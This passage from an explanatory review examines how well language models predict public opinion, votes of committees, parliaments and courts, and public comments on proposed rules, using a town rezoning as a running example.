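Tuning might also make models favour answers that sound generous or tolerant. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested this with three tuned models and 5,441 personas on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They classed one side of nine questions as desirable, such as "increase" for government help with health insurance. They measured how much further the synthetic answers leaned towards that side than the human ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

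All three models leaned towards it on average. The researchers tried several changes to the prompt, including rewording the question neutrally in the third person ("how would this respondent assess…"), telling the model to value logic, and assuring it that nobody would judge the answers. The last three columns show how each change affected the average size of the gap, so a negative number is an improvement.

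| | Average lean | Average size of gap | Third-person rewording | Logic instruction | Sincerity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.224 | 0.314 | −0.065 | −0.051 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.117 | 0.178 | +0.043 | −0.018 | +0.020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.187 | 0.198 | −0.050 | +0.042 | +0.065 |

Rewording helped two of the three models, but the improvement was statistically clear across questions only for the smaller Llama. The logic and sincerity instructions made GPT-4.1-mini clearly worse. To encourage honesty, survey researchers promise people that nobody will judge their answers, but the same promise pushed GPT-4.1-mini further towards respectable answers. Using the third person without the other changes worked more reliably, narrowing the gap for both the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini.

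The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a left-wing default could produce the same average. Some questions help to separate these two explanations. All three models chose the desirable answer too often on the question about drug addiction, where left and right barely differ. On climate change, where left and right differ a lot, both Llama models leaned towards the desirable answer less than people did, which a general left-wing default would not produce. But social desirability does not explain everything either, because GPT-4.1-mini leaned away from the desirable answer on gender roles, which also divide left and right only weakly.

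The human answers may also be more respectable than people's real views, since people adjust what they tell interviewers. The gap between the model's predictions and people's real views could therefore be larger in a secret ballot. Rezoning for apartments sounds generous because it provides homes for people who need them, and a model that favours the generous-sounding side would overestimate support most among the neighbours.

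As in the Swiss study, a general political test would be a poor guide to the model's views on the rezoning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often held strong left-wing and right-wing positions that averaged out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. The council would have to ask the model about the rezoning itself, without giving it a persona.

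### The developer's influence

A company can shape a model's default position through the training text, the people who rate answers, written guidelines and instructions that users don't see. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues looked for the effects of such choices in 19 models. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively its writer probably viewed the person.

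The ratings varied with both the language and the developer's region. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed, with Google's Gemini more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and environmental causes. In the same analysis, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to Grok and Meta's were close to Gemini, which is hard to explain by the opinions of the companies' leaders.

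Barmettler's Swiss study, by contrast, found that a developer's country did not predict the positions of 66 models on the Smartvote questionnaire (p = 0.872). The two findings are compatible. Barmettler asked every question in German, and the questions covered matters such as a minimum wage, on which the US and Chinese governments have little reason to care what a chatbot says. Buyl and colleagues varied the language and included people whom governments care about a great deal. The developer's country probably matters more for a forecast about relations with China than for one about apartments.

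Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and regional differences could come from the training text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of seven small models. It described invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China (log-odds of −0.15). The tuned version favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1 (log-odds of +2.91).

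In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's country or region. A result at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 16 times, so the pattern across companies is only suggestive. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China after tuning, and one, Yi, moved away from China. Qwen's result is hard to dismiss because it favoured even an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, and an instruction to be neutral reduced its preference for China by only 36% to 56%, depending on the wording.

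These experiments show that a developer's choices can change a model's default position, but not that the model projects the developer's own opinions. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful or harmless could shift its views of countries as a side effect, and that their data can't distinguish this from a deliberate aim. Neither they nor Buyl and colleagues asked the models to predict what a group of people thinks. To show that a developer's opinion biases a model's predictions, a study would need independent evidence of that opinion, a default position that matches it, and predictions for real groups that err towards it.

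### Why asking several models may not help

The models in Barmettler's study agreed with one another on the questionnaire more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%), so a council can't rely on averaging the answers of several companies' models to cancel out their default positions. Suppose three models have defaults of 90%, 85% and 80%, each with w = 0.3, and true support is 40%. They predict 55%, 53.5% and 52%, so all three wrongly predict a win, and the council could easily take their agreement as confirmation.

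Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar such errors are. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites. If k models make errors of the same typical size with correlation r between them, averaging reduces that size to:

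error of the average ÷ error of one model = √[r + (1 − r) ÷ k]

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 0.92, so averaging removes only 8% of the error. At a correlation of 0.2, it would remove 32%. Even with an unlimited number of models, averaging would remove just 12% at a correlation of 0.77. The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. The three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging does not remove this shared bias.

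The 0.77 somewhat overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who say 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from other research.

Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make a panel less diverse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on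 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

Legal questions have correct answers, unlike opinions, so these percentages won't carry over to forecasts of a vote. The mechanism could carry over, though, because many models learn from similar text and are tuned in similar ways. Letting models discuss the question doesn't seem to help either, because the simulated groups in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reached consensus far more often than the human groups they replayed.

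## Tests on committees, legislatures and courts

Suppose the town's seven-member planning board has to approve the rezoning before it goes to a ballot. The members' names are public, the minutes show how each of them voted on earlier housing projects, and the local paper quotes them. A model that simulates the board therefore has much more information about each person than one that simulates a thousand anonymous voters, but it also has less room for error. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a large electorate, while a mistake about one board member makes the predicted outcome wrong if the other six split three to three.

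Members of small bodies also bargain and watch each other. One may support the apartments in return for a road repair, and another may join a majority that has already formed. A persona built from a member's opinions doesn't capture these interactions, so researchers often simulate the meeting as well. Much of this work concerns the committee that sets American interest rates.

### How FedSight simulates the Federal Reserve

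The Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, meets eight times a year to raise, lower or hold the bank's main interest rate. Its twelve voting members are seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate all 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024.

The program starts with the figures available two days before a meeting, such as inflation, unemployment and the previous rate decision. It adds the Beige Book, in which the Fed's regional banks describe local business conditions, and a summary of where each policymaker expects interest rates to go. An "analyst", which is a copy of the model with its own instructions, then estimates the odds of a rise or a cut from the prices of interest-rate futures, contracts whose prices reflect what traders expect the Fed to do. An "economist"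 writes three options, typically one for lower rates, one neutral and one for higher rates, with a reason for each.

Three simulated members study this material separately, debate the options and vote. Each represents a type of committee member rather than a named person. Hou and colleagues identified the types by grouping past members by traits such as region, years of service and how strongly they favoured high interest rates. They call the three types regional pragmatists, academic balancers and central policymakers. After the vote, the program writes a statement that the committee might publish. Hou and colleagues simulated each meeting five times.

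The most accurate version required the members to reason in short drafts of at most 30 words per step. It predicted the exact decision at 15 of the 16 meetings (93.75%), and at the other it got the size of a change wrong by a quarter of a percentage point. Two other versions got 14 right, so the short drafts improved the result by only one meeting.

### What 15 out of 16 is worth

The Fed raised rates at its first three meetings of 2023, paused in June, raised them again in July, held them for eight meetings and then cut three times. Always predicting "no change" would have been right at 9 of the 16 meetings, and predicting the same direction as at the previous meeting at 12.

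| | What it had to predict | Right out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FedSight | Direction and size | 15 |
| FedSight | Direction | 16 |
| *Same direction as last time* | Direction | 12 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning method | Direction | 10 |
| *Always "no change"* | Direction | 9 |
| Linear regression | Direction | 5 |

Hou and colleagues compared FedSight with weak statistical models, one of which did worse than always predicting no change. The meetings that matter most to people with mortgages or bonds are the turning points, and FedSight's advantage over the better simple rule comes from four of them: the pause in June 2023, the rate rise that July, the return to holding rates that September and the first cut in September 2024.

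But the simulated members also received the market odds, which reflected traders' own study of the same data and the speeches of Fed officials. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the outcome with the highest market odds was correct, so there is no way to tell whether the simulated debate improved on the forecast from futures prices alone.

Memorisation is a smaller problem than it looks. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, according to *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026). If FedSight used a version with that cutoff, only the first six of the 16 meetings could have been in its training text. FedSight got the direction right at all ten later meetings, though repeating the previous meeting's direction would have been right at nine of them. Its overall accuracy was 15 out of 16, but with so few meetings the 95% interval runs from about 70% to almost 100%.

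Hou and colleagues also compare FedSight with *MiniFed*, an earlier system that Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested on the Fed's eight meetings of 2018. Its simulated members, who had the names, careers and views of real ones, read the economic reports, formed private opinions, presented them, debated and voted. MiniFed got six of the eight decisions right and FedSight got all eight. That year the Fed raised rates at every second meeting and held them at the others, so simply alternating between the two would also have got all eight right.

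### Harder and later meetings

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, made the test deliberately difficult. They selected 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025 and left out any at which the Fed did the same as at the meeting before or after, so repeating the last decision would never have been right. Seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, with views ranging from strongly for high interest rates to strongly for low ones, debated for up to ten rounds without market odds. The simulation got 31 decisions right, one more than always predicting "no change" would have. It predicted 7 of 15 rises but only 4 of 15 cuts. Most of these decisions were probably in the model's training text, so training on text about a decision does not guarantee that a simulation will reproduce it.

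Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas for 17 of the 19 policymakers, 12 of whom vote at any one time. For each question, the program looked up relevant statements by that person and added them to the prompt with current economic figures. An index based on the answers gave the right direction for about 22 of 32 decisions from 2022 to 2025 (69%). Always predicting the most common outcome would have been right for 15 (47%), and repeating the previous direction would have been right for 25. However, Helm and Dassori also find that their index runs about nine months ahead of the actual rate, which repeating the previous direction cannot do.

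The best evidence comes from Kazinnik and Sinclair, who simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026 with a separate persona for each of the twelve voters. The simulations follow the real procedure closely. The chair names the main problem without revealing a preferred rate. Members then assess the economy, with junior members speaking first, and wait until a second round to say which rate they want. The chair proposes a rate and can revise it if enough members signal that they are uncomfortable.

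The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the Fed's rate decision at 91% of meetings, while always predicting "no change" would have been right at 66%. At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed rates, the simulation was right 92% of the time. A simple version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy, was right 66% of the time. The simulation's average error was 0.082 percentage points before the model's training cutoff and 0.091 after it. Only about 22 scheduled meetings came after the cutoff, but this is a much better check for memorisation than most replays offer. The inputs included news summaries and government bond yields, so the simulation could also draw on investors' expectations.

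Mechanically averaging the members' individual views produced forecasts as good as those from the simulated debate, so someone who only wants to know the next interest rate doesn't need to simulate the meeting.

### Who will dissent?

A simulation of named members could predict who will vote against the majority, which futures prices do not show. FedSight cannot do this because its members represent types of people rather than specific individuals. Hou and colleagues report that the simulated members were right 90% of the time, but they compare each vote with the committee's decision, so a simulated dissent would count as an error even if a real member had dissented for the same reason.

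The years studied also had unusually few dissents. Only two of roughly 190 votes in 2023 and 2024 went against the majority, both in late 2024, so predicting that everyone would agree was right about 99% of the time. The four meetings from July to December 2025 had eight dissents. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) finds at least one dissent at 36% of meetings between 1994 and 2025.

MiniFed is one of the few systems with scores for individual members. Most of its simulated members voted in the same direction as the real person at between three and seven of the eight meetings. The simulated committee's decision matched the real one at six meetings, even though one of its members matched at only three.

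Kazinnik and Sinclair found that removing the discussion raised dissent by about 40%. The number of simulated dissents therefore depends on how much discussion the designer includes, and users should not read it as a forecast. In an earlier version of the work, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting and found that adding political pressure made dissent more common. Two governors dissented at the real meeting, but the increase in simulated dissent does not show that the simulation would have identified them.

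Votes are also an incomplete record of what members think. *Reading the Room with AI* finds a correlation of only 0.23 between the share of dissenting votes and its own index of disagreement on the committee. A member who would have preferred a different rate may still vote with the chair, and a persona that accurately expresses that member's opinion will then predict the wrong vote.

### Party lines and defectors

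In a parliament, the simplest prediction is that everyone votes with their party. Members of the European Parliament vote with their political group about 95% of the time, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*. A model that predicted their votes with 92% accuracy would therefore do worse than this simple prediction.

Yet a forecast that gets fewer individual votes right can be more useful. Suppose a government with 104 members of parliament backs a bill against an opposition of 96. Eight government members and two from the opposition defect, so the bill fails by 98 votes to 102. A forecast that everyone will follow their party gets 190 of the 200 votes right but wrongly predicts that the bill will pass. Now suppose a model spots six of the eight government defectors, misses both opposition defectors, and wrongly expects six loyal members on each side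 to defect. It gets only 184 votes right, but it correctly predicts that the bill will fail.

| | Individual accuracy | Defectors found | Loyal members wrongly flagged | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-line rule | 95% | 0 of 10 | 0 | Passes 104–96 |
| Model | 92% | 6 of 10 | 12 | Fails 98–102 |

The party-line rule predicts more individual votes correctly than the model does, but it gets the bill's outcome wrong. The model gives the government a list of 18 possible defectors, a third of whom really defect, which is a reasonable place to start making phone calls. A useful study would therefore report both the share of defectors that the model finds and the share of those it flags who really defect.

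In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives between 2021 and 2024. Their best version used GPT-4o-mini. Each profile contained the member's party and other biographical facts, details of the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 earlier votes. The model assessed each bill from three angles: what the member thinks is right, what the district's voters want and what party leaders want. The simulated leaders voted first, and the other members saw those votes before casting their own.

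The system was right about 92% of the time. Li and colleagues compare it with five statistical models but not with the party-line rule, so the result doesn't show whether the simulation predicts votes better than party alone. Their other tests suggest that party matters a lot. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7% without the step in which leaders vote first, but by less than one point when the district was left out. The leaders' votes in effect supply the party line. This step could also make defectors harder to find, because it encourages every simulated member to follow.

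Memorised voting records do not seem to explain the result. Accuracy was still 90.8% when Li and colleagues replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and 90.1% when they swapped names between members with different views. However, the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which may describe events after some of the votes.

The system's clearest advantage is that it needs little data. The best statistical model reached 86.5% when it learned from only the earliest fifth of the votes, and 91.7%, almost the same as the simulation, when it learned from three fifths. A language model is therefore most useful for predicting the votes of a newly elected member with a short record.

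### The European Parliament

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested how well language models could predict the decisions of 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. Each prompt gave the model a persona consisting of the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. To explain the proposal, the prompt also included speeches by the groups' representatives, in random order and with the names of people and parties removed. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a stated training cutoff before the first vote.

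It achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.793, which does not mean that it got 79.3% of votes right. For each possible answer, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the real votes for that answer that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores of "for", "against" and "abstain", weighting each by how common that answer was. About 77% of the real votes were "for". Always predicting "for" would give a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on that answer, and so an F1 of 0.87. The other two answers would score zero, making the weighted total 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. The model's score of 0.793 is clearly better overall, but not for every group.

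| European group | Model | Always "for" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 | +0.015 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | +0.042 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.768 | +0.099 |
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 | +0.190 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 | +0.309 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | +0.394 |

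The model scored best on centre-left and liberal groups and worst on those at the edges of the political spectrum, as Kreutner and colleagues emphasise. But the simple rule does equally well on the liberals and almost as well on the Socialists, because both groups nearly always vote in favour. The persona helps most with the far right, though the forecast there is still poor.

The model's errors for groups toward either end of the political spectrum seem to reflect its own tendency to support proposals. Without a persona, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals, which is closest to how the Socialists and the liberals voted. With personas, it overpredicted the Conservatives and Reformists' support for environmental proposals and the Left's support for proposals on Ukraine and on digital services that collect people's data.

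Kreutner and colleagues tested how much the speeches mattered by replacing each one with an invented speech that took the opposite side. In this test, which used a version without written reasoning, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Centrist personas mostly kept their votes, but those on the far left and far right switched to "against" much more often. The personas that differed most from the model's default position were thus the easiest to sway.

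Party information had a larger effect. A smaller version of Llama scored 0.681 given only the member's name, barely above the 0.666 from always predicting "for". Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding every other fact raised it only to 0.728.

The simulated members differed from one another within their groups almost as much as real members do, but Kreutner and colleagues say the model struggles to predict when centrist politicians will break with their group. It also almost never predicted abstentions. A real member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid offending either, but simulated members face no consequences for offending them.

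A member's own speech may be a weaker predictor of their vote than their group's position. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* gave models a speech by the member whose vote they had to predict. On a test with equal numbers of votes for and against, Mistral Large was right 75% of the time. Predictions based on the group's majority position, which serves as a ceiling, were right 88% of the time. Mistral's accuracy was 78% when the prompt described every speaker as a man and 71% when it described every speaker as a woman.

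Two Swiss studies found that models performed better on some parties than on others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* built simulated lawmakers from records up to 2023 and had them rate party press releases on proposals from 2024 to 2026. It then compared these ratings with ones based on the same lawmakers' speeches about those proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for Social Democrats, 0.54 for Greens and weaker for the more conservative parties. But *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) found that a model was worse at distinguishing among Social Democrats than among members of other parties. A model can therefore estimate a party's position roughly without being able to predict which members will depart from it.

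### Judges

Courts offer a direct way to test predictions about defectors, because judges who disagree with the majority publish their reasons. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Each model received the facts, a yes-or-no legal question and a profile of an unnamed judge. The profile, which the model itself had worked out from the judge's earlier opinions, placed the judge on 14 scales, such as whether to follow a law's exact text or its purpose.

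Every case counts twice, once for the author of the majority opinion and once for the author of the dissent. A model that ignores the judge gives the same answer both times and gets one right, so its accuracy is 50%.

| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the majority opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | 61.7% |

A study that measured only how well models predicted the Court's rulings would have reported an accuracy of 91%. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of that to models recalling the ruling. The profiles made the models much better at predicting dissenters and slightly worse at predicting the majority. This is a real gain, because profiles that merely confused the models would have left the total at 50%. But on average the models were still wrong about most dissenters. The best of the ten on dissents, Muse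 Spark 1.3, predicted 57% of them correctly.

Dissents make up half of this test, a larger share than in any real ruling of the Court. If the same percentages applied to all nine justices in a 6–3 case, accuracy would be (6 × 82.9 + 3 × 40.6) ÷ 9, or about 69%, with profiles and 64% without them. In a unanimous case, the profiles would lower accuracy.

The profiles seem to capture more than whether a judge is liberal or conservative. Zheng and colleagues' version that gave recent opinions more weight raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and the gain was still 10.1 points when they removed the scale closest to political ideology.

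### What a small board would need

A town's planning board lacks the enormous public records of the Supreme Court, Congress and the Fed, but this may matter less than it seems. In the study by Helm and Dassori, a simple classifier identified which Fed official a persona represented 13% of the time when the persona had only a biography, and 48% of the time when it could also look up three of that official's statements. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. The most recognisable persona was that of the official with the fewest recorded statements. Li and colleagues got better results with 20 earlier votes per member than with the full voting record, which seemed to distract the model from the rest of the profile.

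A model can imitate a board member recognisably and still predict their votes wrongly, and a planning board has no party line to help with the prediction. The town could take 20 earlier housing decisions from the minutes, hide the votes on the most recent ten and ask the model to predict how each member voted on those. Its predictions should be more accurate than simply assuming that each member voted the way they usually did in the first ten. The votes on which a member departed from that habit would show whether the model had learned anything more.

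## Public comments on proposed rules and the reasons minorities give

A council that can still change its rezoning plan needs to know what residents object to, as well as how many will vote against it. The largest record of such objections comes from the American federal government. A federal agency usually publishes a draft of a new rule and invites anyone to comment in writing. It must then consider the comments and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking.

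A single comment can matter even if few people share its view. For example, the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when crews had loaded their wheelchairs. A commenter thought it more important to tell passengers when a wheelchair was not on the aircraft. The final rule requires airlines to say, before the cabin door closes, whether the wheelchair is on board. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) list this in *DOCKET* among their strongest candidates for a rule that adopted wording from a comment. They found such borrowing in about 14% of 1,000 sampled comments that they had paired with related parts of final rules.

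### How DOCKET compares predicted and real comments

DOCKET is a collection of 42.3 million comments that people and organisations sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The test of language models uses 558 rulemakings, with 43,371 separate claims from 13,824 comments. A claim is one point about the proposed rule, for example that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers. Near-identical letters from an organised campaign count as a single comment, and one campaign produced about 98,000 copies.

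Each model received a numbered list of the draft's provisions and had to write the claims that the public was likely to make about them. GPT-4o mini then acted as judge. It compared each predicted claim with up to three of the most similar human claims and labelled each pair as the same, related, different or opposing. Only "the same" counts as a match. Spangher and colleagues calculated two scores for each rulemaking and averaged them:

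claim precision = model claims that match a human claim ÷ all model claims

claim recall = human claims that match a model claim ÷ all human claims

Suppose residents make eight different points about the factory site and a model predicts 20. Five of the predictions match points that residents made, but two of the five match the same one, so they cover only four of the eight. Precision is 5 ÷ 20 = 25% and recall is 4 ÷ 8 = 50%. The council's list includes 15 points that nobody made and omits half of the points that residents did make.

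| | Precision | Recall | Precision with personas | Recall with personas | Claims written with personas, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 times as many |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% | 3.2 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 3.2 times as many |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% | 0.6 times as many |

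Without personas, precision ranged from 18% to 30% (a fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 22%). With personas, each model wrote separate lists as a company, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a state or local government, a law firm and an ordinary citizen, and the researchers pooled them. Recall rose by 12 to 27 points, but precision rose by at most 2.2 points.

Most of the gain in recall came from writing more claims. The judge compares each predicted claim with at most three human ones, so a list of 50 can match no more than 150 human claims. In a rulemaking with 1,000 human claims, that limits recall to 15%, while a list of 150 could reach 45%. Llama 3.3 was an exception. Its recall rose by 12 points with personas even though it wrote about half as many claims, so personas can also make a list more varied.

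### What the unmatched claims are worth

For GPT-5 without personas, 62% of the claims were on the topic of a real comment but made a point that no commenter had made. Another 17% resembled no human claim. A claim that no commenter made may still be sound. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or the people it concerns didn't have time to write to a federal agency. Too few of the model's claims match real comments to forecast well what people will say, but the claims could still be a useful critique of the draft.

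The 18% score is also hard to judge because Spangher and colleagues don't report the same score for people. Two residents who write independently about the factory site may rarely make the same point either. A fair baseline would be the share of one real commenter's claims that other commenters also made.

Human commenters concentrated on 46% of the provisions in a typical rulemaking, while the models spread their claims over 78% to 99%. Without personas, GPT-5 mini typically wrote about 46 claims per rulemaking, although the number of human claims ranged from 3 to 12,857, so the length of its list didn't indicate how controversial a rule was. In the town example, a model like this could give parking, drainage and building materials about as much space as height, when nearly all the letters are about height.

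GPT-5's precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7% when the researchers gave it facts extracted from comments on other rules, a larger gain than personas produced. Its recall fell to 28.6%, so the list became more accurate but less complete. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions. A council could give the model letters about earlier housing projects, though those letters would also steer it towards old objections.

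This test was largely retrospective, because many of the comments were public before developers trained the models. Memorisation could have raised the scores, which makes the low precision more striking. But GPT-5, the newest model tested, ran with little reasoning, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Even a good score would not have shown that a model understands the public, because people choose whether to comment, and commenters include companies and law firms as well as citizens.

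### Outright opposition, moral arguments and experience

Spangher and colleagues also sorted the claims by the action requested of the agency and by type of argument. This comparison covers only GPT-5 mini without personas.

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the provision outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support the provision outright | 2.2% | 12.2% |
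| Procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Moral argument, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Economic argument | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Argument from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 mini rarely opposed the government's proposals (5.1%), but it rarely supported them outright either. Among the claims that took a side, about 70% of the model's and 71% of the people's were against, so the low opposition figure does not necessarily mean that the model was too favourable to the proposals. The model mostly requested amendments where people took firm positions. A council using its list would expect to satisfy most critics with small changes, even though many of them do not want the project at all.

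The prompt may have contributed to this. It was written to elicit concrete points about particular requirements and thresholds, and the natural way to make such a point is to propose a different threshold. Another wording might bring out more outright opposition. A language model assigned the labels in this comparison, and nobody had checked them by hand when Spangher and colleagues published the results. Moderate labelling errors would not remove differences this large, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

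The shortage of moral arguments is a problem for the town because different groups make different kinds of arguments. Across all of DOCKET, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal questions. Labour unions most often wrote about safety. Individuals' arguments were more varied, and they wrote more about fairness and rights than any other group. A list of mostly procedural points, even a long one, therefore leaves out much of what ordinary residents would say.

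Models can write about personal experience when the prompt calls for it. GPT-5 mini, writing as an ordinary citizen about fuel standards for 2018, invented memories of growing up in a soybean-farming town where friends took second jobs or moved away. When Spangher and colleagues compared writing style instead of content, 65% to 80% of the features in the models' comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in human comments on the same rule. A convincing comment from a model is therefore not evidence that anyone has the problem it describes.

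### Whose side the models took

For predictions made without personas, the table shows how often predicted claims agreed with human claims on the same point rather than conflicting with them. "Government" means public bodies that commented on the draft.

| | Government | Industry | Advocacy groups | Labour unions | All commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 56% | 38% | 57% |
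| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 55% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 62% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 46% | 53% |

All five models agreed most with government or industry. Four agreed least with labour unions, and Llama 3.1 agreed least with expert organisations (40%). The gap is small for GPT-5, whose rate of agreement with unions could plausibly be between 53% and 71%. Human commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

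Unions were unpopular with other commenters too. Spangher and colleagues compared union claims in the same way with human claims from other rulemakings at the same agency. The human claims agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. The main text of the paper describes the models as even less favourable to unions than people are, but the direct comparison within rulemakings includes only six pairs of claims. According to the appendix, the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are and simply take the typical commenter's side, which is projection towards the majority.

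The models overlooked unions' claims no more often than other groups' claims. After adjusting for the size of each rulemaking and the mix of agencies, Spangher and colleagues found that every group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what chance would produce. Asking a model to write as a particular group hardly helped it find that group's real claims, but had a much larger effect on which side it took. A council that asks for "the tenants' objections" may therefore get a list that sounds critical but contains no more of the tenants' actual points than a general list would.

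The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a weakness of this part of the study. Four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of the pairs it had labelled as opposing, and usually called them related instead. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with GPT-4o mini on 87%. Two other judges also found that the models agreed least with unions, but they ranked the five models differently. The table is therefore better evidence that the models agree least with unions than of which model to choose.

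### When the total is right and the reasons are wrong

An objection can be worth knowing about even when it cannot change the result. Suppose a town wants to replace paper parking permits with a phone app. A model predicts that 70% of 1,000 residents will support the change, and exactly 70% do.

| | Residents | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Support the app | 700 | 700 |
| Oppose it because of the fee | 100 | 200 |
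| Oppose it because of privacy | 100 | 100 |
| Oppose it because they have no smartphone | 100 | 0 |

The overall error is zero. The council sees a comfortable majority and lowers the fee to please the critics. The 100 residents without smartphones still can't get a permit, although selling permits at the town hall would solve their problem. If all 100 then supported the app, support would rise to 80%. But the council has no electoral reason to look for the problem, since the app passes either way.

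More accurate vote predictions would not help here, because a model could predict the right level of support in every age group and on every street and still attribute the opposition to the fee. A survey question about why people opposed the app would also miss the problem if the listed answers didn't mention smartphones, whereas one letter would be enough to reveal it.

Votes and reasons therefore need different standards of evidence. A council needs to hear from many people to estimate support, and one unusual resident hardly affects the result. But that resident may be the one who has noticed a practical problem, and the council needs only one such person to learn of it. A model that reproduces the most common answers can estimate support well and still leave this person out.

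Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, call a related failure the "illusion of consensus". They describe a hypothetical simulation of a town hall on flood insurance, in which rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all come to support one subsidy plan. The simulated participants cite equity and resilience, but nobody mentions that the plan could force people out of their homes or cost them income from their land. The council should check whether the final arguments still include the participants' particular problems.

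### Speaking about a group and speaking from within it

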